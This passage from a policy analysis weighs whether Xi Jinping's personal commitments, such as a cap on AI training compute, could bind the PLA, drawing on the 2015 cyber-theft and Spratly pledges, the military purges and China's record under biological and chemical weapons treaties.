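The tenders are less reassuring than they look because they leave out classified purchases, and the PLA has concealed purchases before. According to the 2019 notice, NUDT bought equipment under the name "Hunan Guofang Keji University", using four addresses that weren't on the Entity List. Thousands of chips would be harder to hide than a few crates of processors, though the PLA could spread the orders among many buyers.

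The supercomputing centres' buildings and power supply could matter more than the machines now inside them. LineShine draws about 42 megawatts. A modern AI chip needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the same supply could run about 21,000 of them. They would reach 10²⁶ operations in 55 days and the total used to train Grok 4 in about nine months. The chips would be hard to get because Washington bars the sale of the best ones to China, and Chinese companies also want the domestic ones. If Beijing gave a military centre priority for the chips, the centre could cross a 10²⁶ cap within two months of switching them on.

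## Do Xi Jinping's commitments bind the army he commands?

Civilian regulators would have no power to stop a military team from exceeding a training cap on its own supercomputer. Xi Jinping could stop the training run with one instruction, and he would probably also have made the promise to Washington. If any Chinese commitment on AI can bind the army without a published rule, it is one that Xi makes himself.

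### Why his word might be enough

Xi is state president, Party leader and CMC chairman, so a promise he makes to another president doesn't have to pass from a civilian leader to a separate military one.

Nobody in China can realistically overrule Xi. The legislature formally elects the CMC's chairman and can remove him, but in practice it acts after the Party has decided. The authorities announced investigations of two CMC generals in January 2026, and the pair lost their seats on the state commission only in late August, according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026). Chinese courts can't hear lawsuits over acts of defense or diplomacy. Unlike an American president, Xi doesn't risk losing a legislative vote or a court case over an agreement.

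The chairman responsibility system gives Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC), the final say over its decisions. Snape, a political scientist at the University of Glasgow, explains in *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* that the state constitution has provided for the system since 1982, but the Party's charter left it out until 2017. The commission's internal work rules are not public, but Snape describes them from a Chinese journal article that cites them. The chairman must approve troop operations, senior appointments, spending on major projects, important foreign exchanges, and the development of major weapons. He reviews and signs every document issued in the CMC's name. A vice-chairman can't leave Beijing to inspect troops without the chairman's approval.

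This is stricter than the arrangement under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao. According to Mulvenon, in *The Cult of Xi and the Rise of the CMC Chairman*, they left much of the army's business to their senior generals, and PLA watchers spoke of a "vice-chairman responsibility system". One well-connected observer he quotes said that Xi came to the commission's building at least twice a week and had come up with some of the reform plans himself.

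The army's propaganda goes further. Before the 2017 Party congress, an official article told troops to respond resolutely to Xi's "appeals" as well as his requirements and assignments. By that standard, an officer should take seriously even a general remark, such as Xi's line in Shenzhen about keeping AI under human control.

Even on paper, the system has a gap, because most of the chairman's list covers only "major" or "important" matters. Renting 20,000 chips for half a year would cost enough to count as a major project, so the request might reach him. But retraining a downloaded model to pick targets would cost almost nothing, and no rule known outside China would require anyone to ask him.

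### Three surprises

On three occasions, the army's actions seemed to catch China's diplomats or leader unprepared. In each case, most of the evidence about who knew what comes from American officials, and China has released no records.

**The 2007 anti-satellite test.** On 11 January 2007 a Chinese missile destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite about 860 kilometers up, leaving thousands of pieces of debris in orbit. The Foreign Ministry took 12 days to publicly confirm the test. Stephen Hadley, the US national security adviser, publicly questioned whether Hu Jintao had known about it in advance.

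Poor coordination explains the silence well, since diplomats who had been told beforehand would have had a statement ready. The test may also have been a deliberate signal, since Washington had rejected new limits on space weapons a few months earlier, but a government sending a message doesn't usually refuse to discuss it for 12 days. The most convincing explanation is that the test was the next step in a program the leadership had already approved. American intelligence had watched earlier flights in which the same missile hit nothing. Hu could easily have approved the program without knowing the test date or thinking about the debris, and nobody had to consult the diplomats.

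Exactly four years later, in 2011, China's J-20 stealth fighter made its first flight while the US defense secretary, Robert Gates, was in Beijing to repair military ties. Gates raised it with Hu a few hours after the flight. He later recalled that Hu and the other civilians in the room seemed surprised, and that Hu consulted his officers before answering. Hu told him the flight was a scientific test unrelated to the visit.

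Many Americans suspected that officers who resented the visit had timed the flight as a signal, and the timing does look pointed. Hu may also have known about the flight and pretended otherwise. But photographs of the J-20 taxiing had circulated online for weeks, so a first flight was due, and test pilots choose their days by the weather and the condition of the aircraft. Someone in the air force should still have noticed that the dates clashed and told Hu's office. Either nobody noticed, or someone did and let the flight go ahead.

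A large Chinese balloon drifted across Alaska, Canada and the continental United States from late January 2023 until an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. Secretary of State Antony Blinken had just postponed a trip to Beijing because of it. China's Foreign Ministry called it a civilian weather airship that had blown off course, and expressed regret. The US government said it belonged to a military surveillance program that had flown over more than 40 countries, and put an institute of the electronics conglomerate CETC on its export blacklist. In June, President Biden said Xi had been embarrassed because he hadn't known where the balloon was.

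A deliberate signal is the weakest explanation here, since Beijing wanted Blinken's visit. American officials who tracked the balloon thought unusual winds might have pushed it north from a course toward the Pacific islands. A routine launch is more plausible. If balloons had flown for years without much protest, no officer would have considered another launch a "major military activity" that needed the chairman's signature. The handling of the balloon after it entered American airspace reflects worse on the system, because somebody in the PLA should have warned the Foreign Ministry.

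The first two cases took place under Hu, when the vice-chairmen had more freedom, so they reveal little about Xi's control. The balloon is the only case that tests his system, seven years after he reorganized the command structure. It suggests that a routine program can embarrass the chairman without anyone disobeying him or breaking a rule, and much military AI work would be similarly routine. A cyber unit that tests a new hacking agent every week would be unlikely to ask Xi each time. If he had promised Washington advance notice of dangerous tests, the unit would need to know which of its tests counted as dangerous.

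### What the purges show

Xi has purged senior officers in two waves. The first, from 2012 to 2015, mainly hit lower-ranking generals, though it also brought down Xu Caihou, a former CMC vice-chairman. The second began in July 2023 with the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. Xi has since removed five of the six officers who sat on the CMC with him after the 2022 Party congress.

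| Officer | Role | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Li Shangfu | Defense minister, earlier in charge of weapons buying | Vanished from public view in August 2023; expelled from the Party in June 2024; suspended death sentence in May 2026 |
| Miao Hua | Head of the Political Work Department, which manages promotions | Suspended in 2024; expelled in October 2025 |
| He Weidong | CMC vice-chairman | Vanished in March 2025; expelled in October 2025 |
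| Zhang Youxia | Senior CMC vice-chairman | Under investigation from January 2026; expelled in September 2026 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Under investigation from January 2026; expelled in September 2026 |

The sixth, Zhang Shengmin, ran the military's anti-corruption body from 2017 and replaced He Weidong as vice-chairman, according to CNA's *China names new Central Military Commission vice chair*. As of November 2026, Xi and Zhang Shengmin are the commission's only members, and its other five seats are empty. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted more than 100 senior officers removed between 2022 and February 2026, as cited in The Rio Times' *China’s Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026).

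Xi appears to be in complete control. No Chinese leader in decades has removed so many commanders, and there is no public sign that any resisted. The purge reached even Zhang Youxia, who had been his closest ally in uniform. Snape thinks Xi's rules and reforms had already weakened the CMC as a check on its chairman, so the loss of its generals continued a trend. She also expects decisions to reach the theater commands more directly than before. Guoguang Wu, a political scientist who compares Xi to Stalin, argues that continual purges keep possible rivals off balance. On either account, an officer would be very unlikely to defy a clear order from Xi to stop an AI project.

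The other reading starts from Xi's apparent ignorance of what these men, whom he had promoted himself, were doing. CNA's *China's former defence ministers Wei Fenghe, Li Shangfu given suspended death sentences* notes that Li had overseen weapons design and procurement and that Wei had commanded the Rocket Force. New weapons and nuclear missiles were the two areas where Xi most needed honest reports. In July 2023 the Equipment Development Department asked the public for tips about bidding abuses going back to October 2017. That doesn't prove that the abuses lasted nearly six years, but it shows how far back investigators thought they had to look. By comparison, the PLA institute's training run in the earlier example would take less than four months.

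In *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, Wuthnow (2026), a researcher at the US National Defense University, tested explanations for the purges against the careers of 43 purged officers named in a Pentagon report. Of the 15 who fell before June 2024, 13 had links to the Rocket Force or the Equipment Development Department, while 21 of the 25 who fell later came from other parts of the military. He concludes that Xi mainly wanted an army ready to fight by 2027, and that the Rocket Force scandal led investigators to other cases. Factional rivalry explains fewer of the purges, since most of the 43 had no career link to He Weidong or Miao Hua.

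Wuthnow's assessment supports both readings of the purges. They show that Xi can remove anyone, but he wouldn't have needed them if officers had obeyed his earlier orders to clean up the army. Wuthnow judges that Xi has not yet achieved "absolute leadership" of the army.

The official charges don't settle the matter. A *PLA Daily* editorial, printed in English by China Daily (2026), accused Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli of "trampling on and undermining" the chairman's ultimate responsibility. *When Loyalty Becomes Liability*, from the Swedish policy institute ISDP, takes this to mean that they bypassed or diluted Xi's authority. The editorial also accused them of fueling corruption. The September announcement of their expulsion listed corruption, dereliction of duty and being "disloyal and dishonest to the party". If the men did keep things from Xi, that supports the second reading. But the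 Party writes such charges to justify a removal, and Wuthnow warns that they may be a pretext.

For a commitment to restrain AI, Xi's ability to detect violations matters more than his power to punish them. Corruption gives a rival bidder who loses a contract a reason to complain. A secret training run that breaks a promise to the Americans has no obvious victim inside the PLA, since the engineers get a better model and their commander gets a better score on modernization.

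### What an order needs

Suppose Xi promises Washington a cap of 10²⁶ operations, means it, and tells the CMC that no military body may exceed the cap. To ensure compliance, the PLA would need a written rule, someone to check, a penalty for violations, and reports that Xi can believe.

Issuing the rule is the easiest part. Xi can sign a regulation whenever he wants, though his staff would first have to define a training run. He can also punish officers severely, as the death sentences show. But those sentences were for taking bribes, and an officer who broke an arms limit to strengthen the army might reasonably hope for more sympathy.

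It is harder to find someone to inspect the PLA's compliance. Under Xi's 2016 reforms, the PLA watches itself through political officers, military prosecutors and discipline inspectors. Purges then removed leaders of the political department and the military courts, and Wuthnow thinks only the discipline inspectors were left intact. They investigate graft, and would need new skills to read a data center's logs and to tell one large training run from several small ones. Saunders, in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, points to evidence that the inspectors' former chief, Zhang Shengmin, was himself under investigation in September 2023.

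Xi could give the MSS or the MPS access to PLA communications and operations. Saunders, a colleague of Wuthnow's, lists this among four ways for Xi to tighten his control over the army. He notes that it was not an option in the past because the PLA guarded its autonomy, and that secrecy has long been a source of the PLA's power within the government. The purges may have made such access easier to impose. The MSS could probably audit a military computer better than an anti-graft team could, but its own hackers might want the same AI models.

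The remaining problem is truthful reporting, and the chairman responsibility system includes mechanisms meant to solve it. Lower bodies must ask for instructions on important matters and report back on what they did. Inspectors check that they carried out decisions, and an information service is supposed to send verified facts upward. In 2018 the CMC sent six teams to inspect how well units followed the system. Snape says that outsiders cannot tell whether the system works as intended, and that too many requests for instructions can cause logjams.

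Xi's time is also limited. Saunders says Xi relied on generals who turned out to be corrupt because top-level attention is the scarcest resource in government. If every training run above 10²⁴ operations needed Xi's approval, he would have to review technical files that he couldn't judge. If only runs above the cap needed his approval, the people who wanted to break the cap would decide whether to ask him.

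Officers have practice telling superiors what they want to hear. The PLA's press complains of "sham combat readiness", including poor training that looks good on paper. A unit that can fake a readiness drill can also report one large run as three smaller ones. Fear might make this worse. A 2017 CMC circular, quoted by Mulvenon, instructed the army to obey Xi's orders and "never worry him", which an anxious colonel could take as advice to keep bad news to himself. The campaign now also threatens officials who underperform, NPR reported. The same colonel might face punishment for missing the army's 2027 modernization goals as well as for breaking the cap, and Xi mentions the goals far more often in his speeches.

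The vacancies weaken enforcement for now. Jamestown Foundation's *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA* notes that neither Xi nor Zhang Shengmin is a professionally trained military officer and calls their two-man commission arguably dysfunctional. Acting or unannounced officers hold many posts below it. In CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild*, Nathan Attrill of ASPI says Xi remains cautious about giving them permanent appointments and the authority that goes with them. An acting department head is badly placed to shut down another service's favorite project. The disruption also affects civilian officials. The October 2026 plenum confirmed the expulsion of Jin Zhuanglong, a former head of the industry ministry, according to Business Today's *China's Communist Party expels 33 senior officials*. That ministry would probably have to pass an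 AI limit on to the arms makers.

Agreements on the safety of military encounters at sea do seem to reach the PLA. On 20 November 2026, its navy finished talks on this subject with the US military in Shanghai. The navy said the talks aimed to implement the two leaders' consensus, according to Global Times (2026). The two sides also reviewed how they had followed their written rules for such encounters that year. The phrase about consensus is standard wording and proves little. But officers have written rules to follow, they meet regularly, and American crews see how Chinese pilots fly. An AI promise covering computers inside PLA buildings has nothing similar.

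### If Xi changes his mind, or leaves

Because no one can veto Xi's orders, he can withdraw one as easily as he gives it. If he decided that a cap was hurting the army, he could cancel it quickly, and the CMC wouldn't have to publish the decision. American officials might still believe in the limit months after it ended. He cares about his reputation at summits and would risk it if they found out, but he would weigh that against his reasons for cancelling the cap.

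Xi can get the constitution amended in his favor, so he won't feel bound by his own military regulation. *China in Xi's "New Era"* (2018) recounts how, after Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues introduced fixed terms and regular handovers to stop one person from gathering too much power. In 2018 the legislature removed the presidency's two-term limit so that Xi could stay. A treaty would at least give other governments the right to object, and he would have to withdraw from it or break it, whereas an oral assurance could simply lapse. Xi's 2015 pledges to President Obama are the best-known test of how long his assurances last.

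Xi's departure would raise different problems, but observers widely expect him to seek a fourth term as leader at the next Party congress, due in the second half of 2027. According to AP's *China’s military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026), a new CMC is expected that autumn. If Xi stays, the leader who made the promise will still be in power, though new generals will have to learn about it.

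If Xi hands over only some of his posts, the chain of command could split. Jiang Zemin stayed on as chairman of the Central Military Commission for two years after Hu Jintao took over the Party in 2002. Under Xi's current doctrine, one person should lead both the Party and the commission, but he could make an exception for himself. A foreign government would then have a promise from the head of the army but meet a different leader at summits, who never made that promise. Even an orderly handover leaves a gap of four to six months between a new chairman taking over the Party's commission and the legislature electing him to the state one. The 2017 change to the Party charter was meant to remove any doubt about who commands during that gap.

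Saunders expects Xi's successor to have less power in the Party, less knowledge of military affairs and fewer contacts among the generals. Under an older bargain that scholars call "conditional compliance", the Party let the PLA run its own affairs in return for political loyalty. Saunders thinks a weaker leader might have to offer the PLA some of that freedom again. The new chairman could repeat Xi's commitment and still lack the political power to send inspectors into a military laboratory.

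## Did Xi's 2015 pledges change what soldiers and spies did?

On 25 September 2015, Xi stood beside President Obama at the White House and said that the Chinese government would not steal business secrets by hacking and that China did not intend to militarize the Spratly Islands, a group of disputed reefs in the South China Sea. Neither assurance was a treaty, and Xi already chaired the CMC, so what the PLA and the MSS did next is a fair test of whether his word alone can restrain them.

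### The words on hacking

Both governments published the same sentence on hacking. It appears in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) and in a White House fact sheet that the law firm Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain* quotes. Each part of the sentence leaves something out:

- Neither government will "conduct or knowingly support" the theft. Hackers who act on their own don't put China in breach.
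- The promise covers "cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. Paying an engineer to walk out with the documents is a different crime.
- The thief must act "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Stealing a missile design for the PLA is therefore allowed, even if a private contractor holds it, as Carrier Management (2015) pointed out at the time.

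Xi's spoken version was broader, at least through his interpreter. According to the American Presidency Project's transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), he said the two governments would not engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property, and he didn't limit the pledge to theft for a particular purpose.

Two days earlier he had denied that the Chinese government stole commercial secrets in any form. The security firm CrowdStrike's *U.S. - China Cyber Agreement* treated this denial as routine face-saving but still treated the agreement as important, because China had never before accepted a difference between ordinary spying and industrial espionage. Because Beijing denied the theft, it couldn't announce that it had stopped, so Washington had to judge compliance from the outside.

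The agreement also set up a hotline and a ministerial dialogue that would meet twice a year. The Chinese participants were to be the ministries of public security, state security and justice, and the state internet office. The PLA was not included, although the only Chinese officials the United States had charged with this kind of hacking were five PLA officers.

### What the security firms saw

CrowdStrike reported in October 2015 that it had blocked hackers linked to the Chinese government at seven American companies, five in technology and two in pharmaceuticals. The first attempt came on 26 September, the day after Xi's promise. CrowdStrike's co-founder, Dmitri Alperovitch, said the firm had seen "no change in behavior", according to PBS's *Despite cyberagreement, Chinese cyberattacks on U.S. companies continue*. The blog emptywheel's *CloudStrike's Own Announcement Makes It Clear It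 Doesn't Have Proof* (2015) objected that the firm had inferred the hackers' purpose from the kind of companies they attacked. The objection is fair, because the firm's software stopped the intrusions, so probably nobody saw which files the hackers wanted.

The best data came from another security firm, FireEye, in June 2016. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviewed 72 groups suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. Since early 2013 they had broken into 262 networks, 182 of them belonging to American organizations and the rest to organizations in 25 other countries or territories. According to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), the monthly count of break-ins was over 70 in April 2014 and under five in May 2016. Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low* (2016) estimated from FireEye's chart that there were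 about ten a month after the agreement. On those figures, most of the fall came before Xi's pledges.

FireEye's chart counts active compromises, so a break-in that lasted six months presumably appears in six monthly totals. It covers only the networks FireEye had access to, mainly its customers'. Companies often took months to notice an intruder, so the count for May 2016, published a month later, was almost certainly too low. These problems are unlikely to account for a fall of more than 90 percent, but the true figure for early 2016 could easily have been two or three times higher than the chart shows.

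Reporters drew different conclusions from the same data. Reuters wrote in *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) that China "appears to be abiding" by its pledge, while The Diplomat wrote in *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline* (2016) that the pledge had had a small impact. Both could be right, because China could have kept the promise mostly by continuing what it was already doing.

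### Why the hacking fell

The indictments best fit the timing of the decline. The US Justice Department charged the five PLA officers on 19 May 2014, and FireEye dates the decline from the middle of that year. Publicity alone had not been enough, since more than 70 compromises were active 14 months after FireEye exposed one of the PLA's hacking units in February 2013.

Obama signed an order in April 2015 that let him freeze the assets of foreign hackers and those who profited from them, and by that September his officials were openly preparing to use it against China. About two weeks before the summit, Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, who headed the Party commission that supervises the police and state security, to Washington to negotiate. The threat of sanctions probably explains why China signed, but it can't have started a decline that began nearly a year before the order. FireEye did see a further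 drop just before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment. FireEye's Kevin Mandia counted the sanctions threat among several causes, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*.

Xi was also taking control of the army's hackers for his own reasons. He created the Strategic Support Force on 31 December 2015, too late to explain why the numbers began to fall, though it could help explain why they stayed low. His campaign against officers who used state resources for private ends started earlier. If some PLA hackers had been stealing company secrets on the side, he had good reason to stop them whatever Obama wanted, and the pledge required little more of him.

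FireEye found no coordinated shift, though a single order from the top should have produced a fairly uniform change. One group went on attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016 with the same tools. Another stopped breaking into American organizations but continued in Taiwan, India and Japan. FireEye doubted that the Chinese government directed all 72 groups equally closely.

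The pledge itself probably had a modest effect, mainly in prolonging a lull that American pressure and Xi's own reforms had already produced.

### The hacking that continued

FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals for them, though FireEye didn't see them take any data. Another group collected files on navigation software from an American technology company. Such software has both civilian and military uses, and FireEye wrote that it couldn't classify a theft like this without knowing who used the data. An interview in The Cipher Brief's *Chinese Cyber Spies Target Asian Neighbors* made a similar point about South Korean and Japanese conglomerates, which sell to both consumers and armies.

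In June 2016 a senior American official said the government wasn't ready to say that China was fully complying with the 2015 agreement, NDTV reported. By 2018 American agencies disagreed publicly. In March the Trade Representative's office found that China was still hacking American firms for commercial information "in contravention of the agreement", Asia Times reported. In July the State Department said only that it was "monitoring" China's adherence, according to *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018).

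The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative was justifying tariffs, so it had a reason to find a breach. But its follow-up that November, *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018), also relied on evidence from outside the office. FireEye had seen dormant Chinese groups become active again. CrowdStrike's chief technology officer said in September 2018 that activity had been increasing for a year and a half, or since early 2017, well before the first tariffs. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency spoke of a "resurgence" over the previous year, which implies that activity really had declined before then.

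Prosecutors brought three cases late that year, and they differ a lot as evidence of a broken promise:

| Case | What prosecutors alleged | Does it show a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Xu Yanjun, MSS officer, October 2018 | He courted an employee of an American aircraft engine maker to get its trade secrets | Not clearly, because he worked mostly through a person and not a network |
| Jet engine hackers, October 2018 | Two MSS officers ran six hackers and two company insiders | No, because the hacking ended in May 2015 |
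| APT10, December 2018 | Two employees of a Tianjin company hacked firms in association with the local MSS bureau | Yes, if the allegations are true, because the campaign ran from 2006 to 2018 |

The end date of the jet engine case, which comes from The Washington Times (2018), fits poorly with the Trade Representative's office's listing of the case under "ongoing" espionage. The strongest case is against APT10, a group that targeted firms managing other companies' computer systems. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* reports Rosenstein's view that the alleged hacking violated the 2015 commitment. Neither of the two defendants appears to have stood trial, and China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations fabricated. An American jury did convict Xu in 2021.

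### From the army to state security

In 2014 the United States charged PLA officers with hacking. In 2018 all three cases involved the Ministry of State Security or its contractors, and CrowdStrike's technology chief also blamed the ministry for most of the new breaches. Many analysts conclude that the hacking moved from the army to the ministry.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With the Ministry of State Security Charged*, APT10 had been active since at least 2006, and the jet engine hackers had started in 2010. These groups were already stealing from companies while the PLA was, rather than taking over from it in 2015, and they were still doing so, or had started again, after the PLA cut back. Some work may also have moved from the PLA to the ministry, but indictments can't show that because they depend on which cases investigators could solve.

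The army didn't stop entirely either. In 2020 the United States charged four PLA members with the 2017 theft of data on about 145 million Americans from Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Most of that data was personal, so it may have served intelligence work that the agreement didn't cover, but prosecutors also accused the four of stealing trade secrets.

The MSS took part in the dialogue meant to make the agreement work and the army didn't, yet the MSS was not the better behaved of the two. Representation at the talks therefore doesn't seem to have been what mattered. The FBI had put army officers' names and photographs on wanted posters, and Xi was already reorganizing their units.

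### The promise about the reefs

Xi's statement on the Spratlys was looser. In the transcript, he said that China's construction there did not target any country and that China "does not intend to pursue militarization". Xinhua's *China not to pursue militarization of Nansha Islands in South China Sea* (2015), which uses the Chinese name for the Spratlys, kept the word "intend" in its text but dropped it from the headline. Xi was responding to Obama, who had raised the "militarization of disputed areas" a few minutes earlier, and neither man defined "militarization".

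China's 49-item list of the visit's outcomes omits the sentence, though it includes matters as minor as a shared garden project. The omission suggests the two sides hadn't negotiated the sentence.

By then China had turned seven reefs into artificial islands with dredged sand, and a 3,000-meter runway at Fiery Cross Reef was nearly finished. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a project of a Washington think tank, tracked the work in commercial satellite images. In August 2016 it identified hangars for 24 fighter jets on each of Fiery Cross, Subi and Mischief reefs. In December it found anti-aircraft guns, and what looked like short-range missile defenses, on all seven islands. Early in 2017 the images showed shelters with retractable roofs that looked suited to missile launchers.

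The missiles themselves are harder to see, but in May 2018 CNBC reported that China had placed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on the three largest islands, citing people who knew of American intelligence reports. China's Foreign Ministry didn't deny the report. A spokeswoman defended the "necessary national defense facilities" and said that nobody who respected China's sovereignty had reason to worry.

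In April 2015, five months before Xi spoke, the Foreign Ministry said China's construction in the South China Sea would partly serve military defense. In December 2016 the Defense Ministry called the installations mainly defensive and compared them to keeping a slingshot ready when someone swaggers up to your front door. If "militarization" means preparing to attack, as these statements imply, Xi kept his word. Chinese officials also said American warships were militarizing the area, since one had sailed close to Subi Reef in October 2015.

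The defensive argument is reasonable for guns that protect a radar station, but much weaker for missiles that can hit ships hundreds of kilometers away and hangars for 72 fighters. The runway can't have been a response to the American patrol, because it came first.

Nothing suggests that the PLA defied Xi here. The chairman has to approve "major" military projects, and building three air bases at sea surely counts as one. Either he never meant the phrase to exclude air bases or he changed his mind, and in both cases the engineers would not have received an order to stop.

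### What made the difference

Outsiders could monitor construction on the reefs far better than they could monitor the hacking. Anyone could buy a satellite image of a hangar, while security firms saw only part of the hacking and had to guess at its purpose. Yet the hacking fell and the construction continued, so good monitoring isn't enough by itself to make China keep a pledge.

Penalties, and especially their timing, look more important. Washington charged PLA officers and threatened sanctions before Xi made his hacking pledge. It penalized China over the reefs only after China had built on them. In 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to RIMPAC, a large naval exercise, and in 2020 the Commerce Department blacklisted 24 Chinese companies that had helped build the islands.

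The wording mattered too. The hacking agreement forbids an act specific enough for a prosecutor to describe in an indictment. "Militarization" could mean anything from bringing in a rifle to building an air base, so China could always say that it had kept its promise.

But Xi also had much less to lose from restraint in the first case. Stealing a solar company's price list, as the officers charged in 2014 allegedly did, was a sideline for the PLA, while holding disputed territory is one of its main jobs. Two cases aren't enough to tell how much of the difference came from American penalties and how much from the PLA's priorities.

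Xi's statement that AI must always remain under human control is closer to his Spratly pledge than to the hacking agreement, since it has no agreed definition or penalty, and satellites could not detect a breach. A promise not to use AI agents against foreign hospitals would be closer to the hacking agreement because victims could report attacks. Even then, the record since 2015 suggests that Washington should name the MSS and its contractors in the text as well as the PLA, and expect to keep up the pressure for more than two years.

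## How well has China kept its arms-control commitments?

Xi's 2015 pledges were a sentence in a fact sheet and a remark at a press conference. China has also made formal promises that apply to its soldiers and military scientists in treaties on biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear tests. Some of these treaties allow foreigners to check on China much more closely than others do.

Much of the evidence comes from the US State Department, which publishes a yearly report on whether countries keep their arms-control promises. The department relies on intelligence that it mostly doesn't release, and China is the main rival of the United States. In 2020 the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized the department for offering little evidence. Still, the department's exact wording matters because some of its accusations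 are stronger than others. It writes that Russia and North Korea are "in violation" of the biological weapons treaty but uses weaker phrases for China.

### Biological weapons: no inspectors

China joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in November 1984. Under Article I, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification" for protective or peaceful purposes. Under Article II, they must destroy any weapons they already have or turn the material to peaceful use. The promise covers the whole state, including its army. A PLA laboratory may lawfully grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a bomb. Compliance therefore depends largely on purpose, which outsiders can rarely see.

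The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Since 1987 its members have exchanged annual reports on matters such as disease outbreaks, high-security laboratories and defensive research. The commitment to file them is politically but not legally binding, and only a little over 110 of the 186 members filed in 2024. China has filed every year since 1989. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto.

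*The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the defense and public security ministries in the group that coordinates China's work on the convention, along with the health, agriculture and customs authorities. It does not list the Ministry of State Security. A Chinese biosafety law in force since April 2021 bans developing, making or possessing biological weapons.

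The U.S. State Department (2025) alleges in its report covering 2024 that China had an offensive biological weapons program from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s. It says China "reportedly" weaponized ricin, botulinum toxin and the bacteria that cause anthrax, plague, cholera and tularemia. China's annual reports have never mentioned such a program or the two production sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, that the department names. The department says it lacks the information to tell whether China ever dismantled the program.

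Beijing had made no promise under the convention until it joined in 1984, so the alleged breach would consist of the program's last few years and any failure to destroy what was left. The department places production before China signed "in 1972", but the government in Taiwan signed that year, not Beijing.

The allegations about current work are vaguer. The department reports that Chinese military medical institutions researched toxins and biotechnology with "potential" weapons applications in 2024, and that China's annual reports omit research on marine toxins. The department says this "raises concern" about Article I, which is well short of finding that China has a weapons program. In The Washington Times (2024), James Madsen, a retired director at a US Army chemical defense institute, described China as the world leader in knowledge of marine toxins. That knowledge would help someone make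 weapons, but it would also help someone develop antidotes, which is why the US Army studies toxins. In December 2021 the US Commerce Department put the PLA's Academy of Military Medical Sciences on its export blacklist. The academy had also helped develop one of China's Covid-19 vaccines.

The State Department also thinks that China could "probably" use publicly available AI tools to advance work related to biological weapons. The Washington Times (2025) reported this as a claim that the Chinese military *is* using AI for such work, but the department claimed only that China probably has the ability, which many other countries also have.

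China says it has always carried out its obligations. It also wants a verification mechanism, which it called the most effective way to ensure compliance in a working paper it submitted. This is evidence against a large hidden program, but China has risked little by the proposal so far because the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001. China has been less forthcoming in private talks. In 2020 its officials missed a video meeting with American arms-control officials about biological weapons, citing unspecified technical problems, according to The Washington Times (2021).

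### Chemical weapons: inspectors inside a PLA institute

China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in January 1993 and ratified it in April 1997, four days before it took effect. Members may not develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons. Unlike the BWC, the treaty has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

The checks work in three stages:

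1. **Declarations.** Each member must "make annual declarations regarding the relevant chemicals and facilities", as the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) quotes the treaty. The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and others with almost no civilian use, while Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that industry also needs.
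2. **Routine inspections.** OPCW teams visit declared sites to compare what they find with the paperwork.
3. **Challenge inspections.** Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state can shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons but can't refuse the visit. No member has ever made such a request.

In its first declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, China acknowledged that it had once had chemical weapons production facilities, as have 13 other members. It has never acknowledged a biological weapons program, if it had one. This may be because only the chemical weapons treaty provides for inspections, which could have exposed a hidden factory.

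The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs the daily work of implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention in China, and 17 agencies meet to coordinate it. In 2023 China declared 1,450 plant sites, and the 1,390 that were large enough for inspection made up about 28 percent of the world's inspectable sites, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023). By March 2025 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had carried out 710 inspections in China, according to the ministry's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025).

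The OPCW had carried out 621 inspections in China by April 2023. Of these, 146 concerned weapons that Japan left behind in the Second World War, and the other 475 were of China's own declared activities. According to a government white paper published by China Daily, there had been 508 inspections of civilian industry by the end of 2024, which suggests about 20 a year. At that rate, inspectors would need around 70 years to visit every site once. The inspections can still deter cheating, because managers don't know which plants the OPCW will choose, but the totals don't mean that inspectors have visited most of the Chinese chemical industry.

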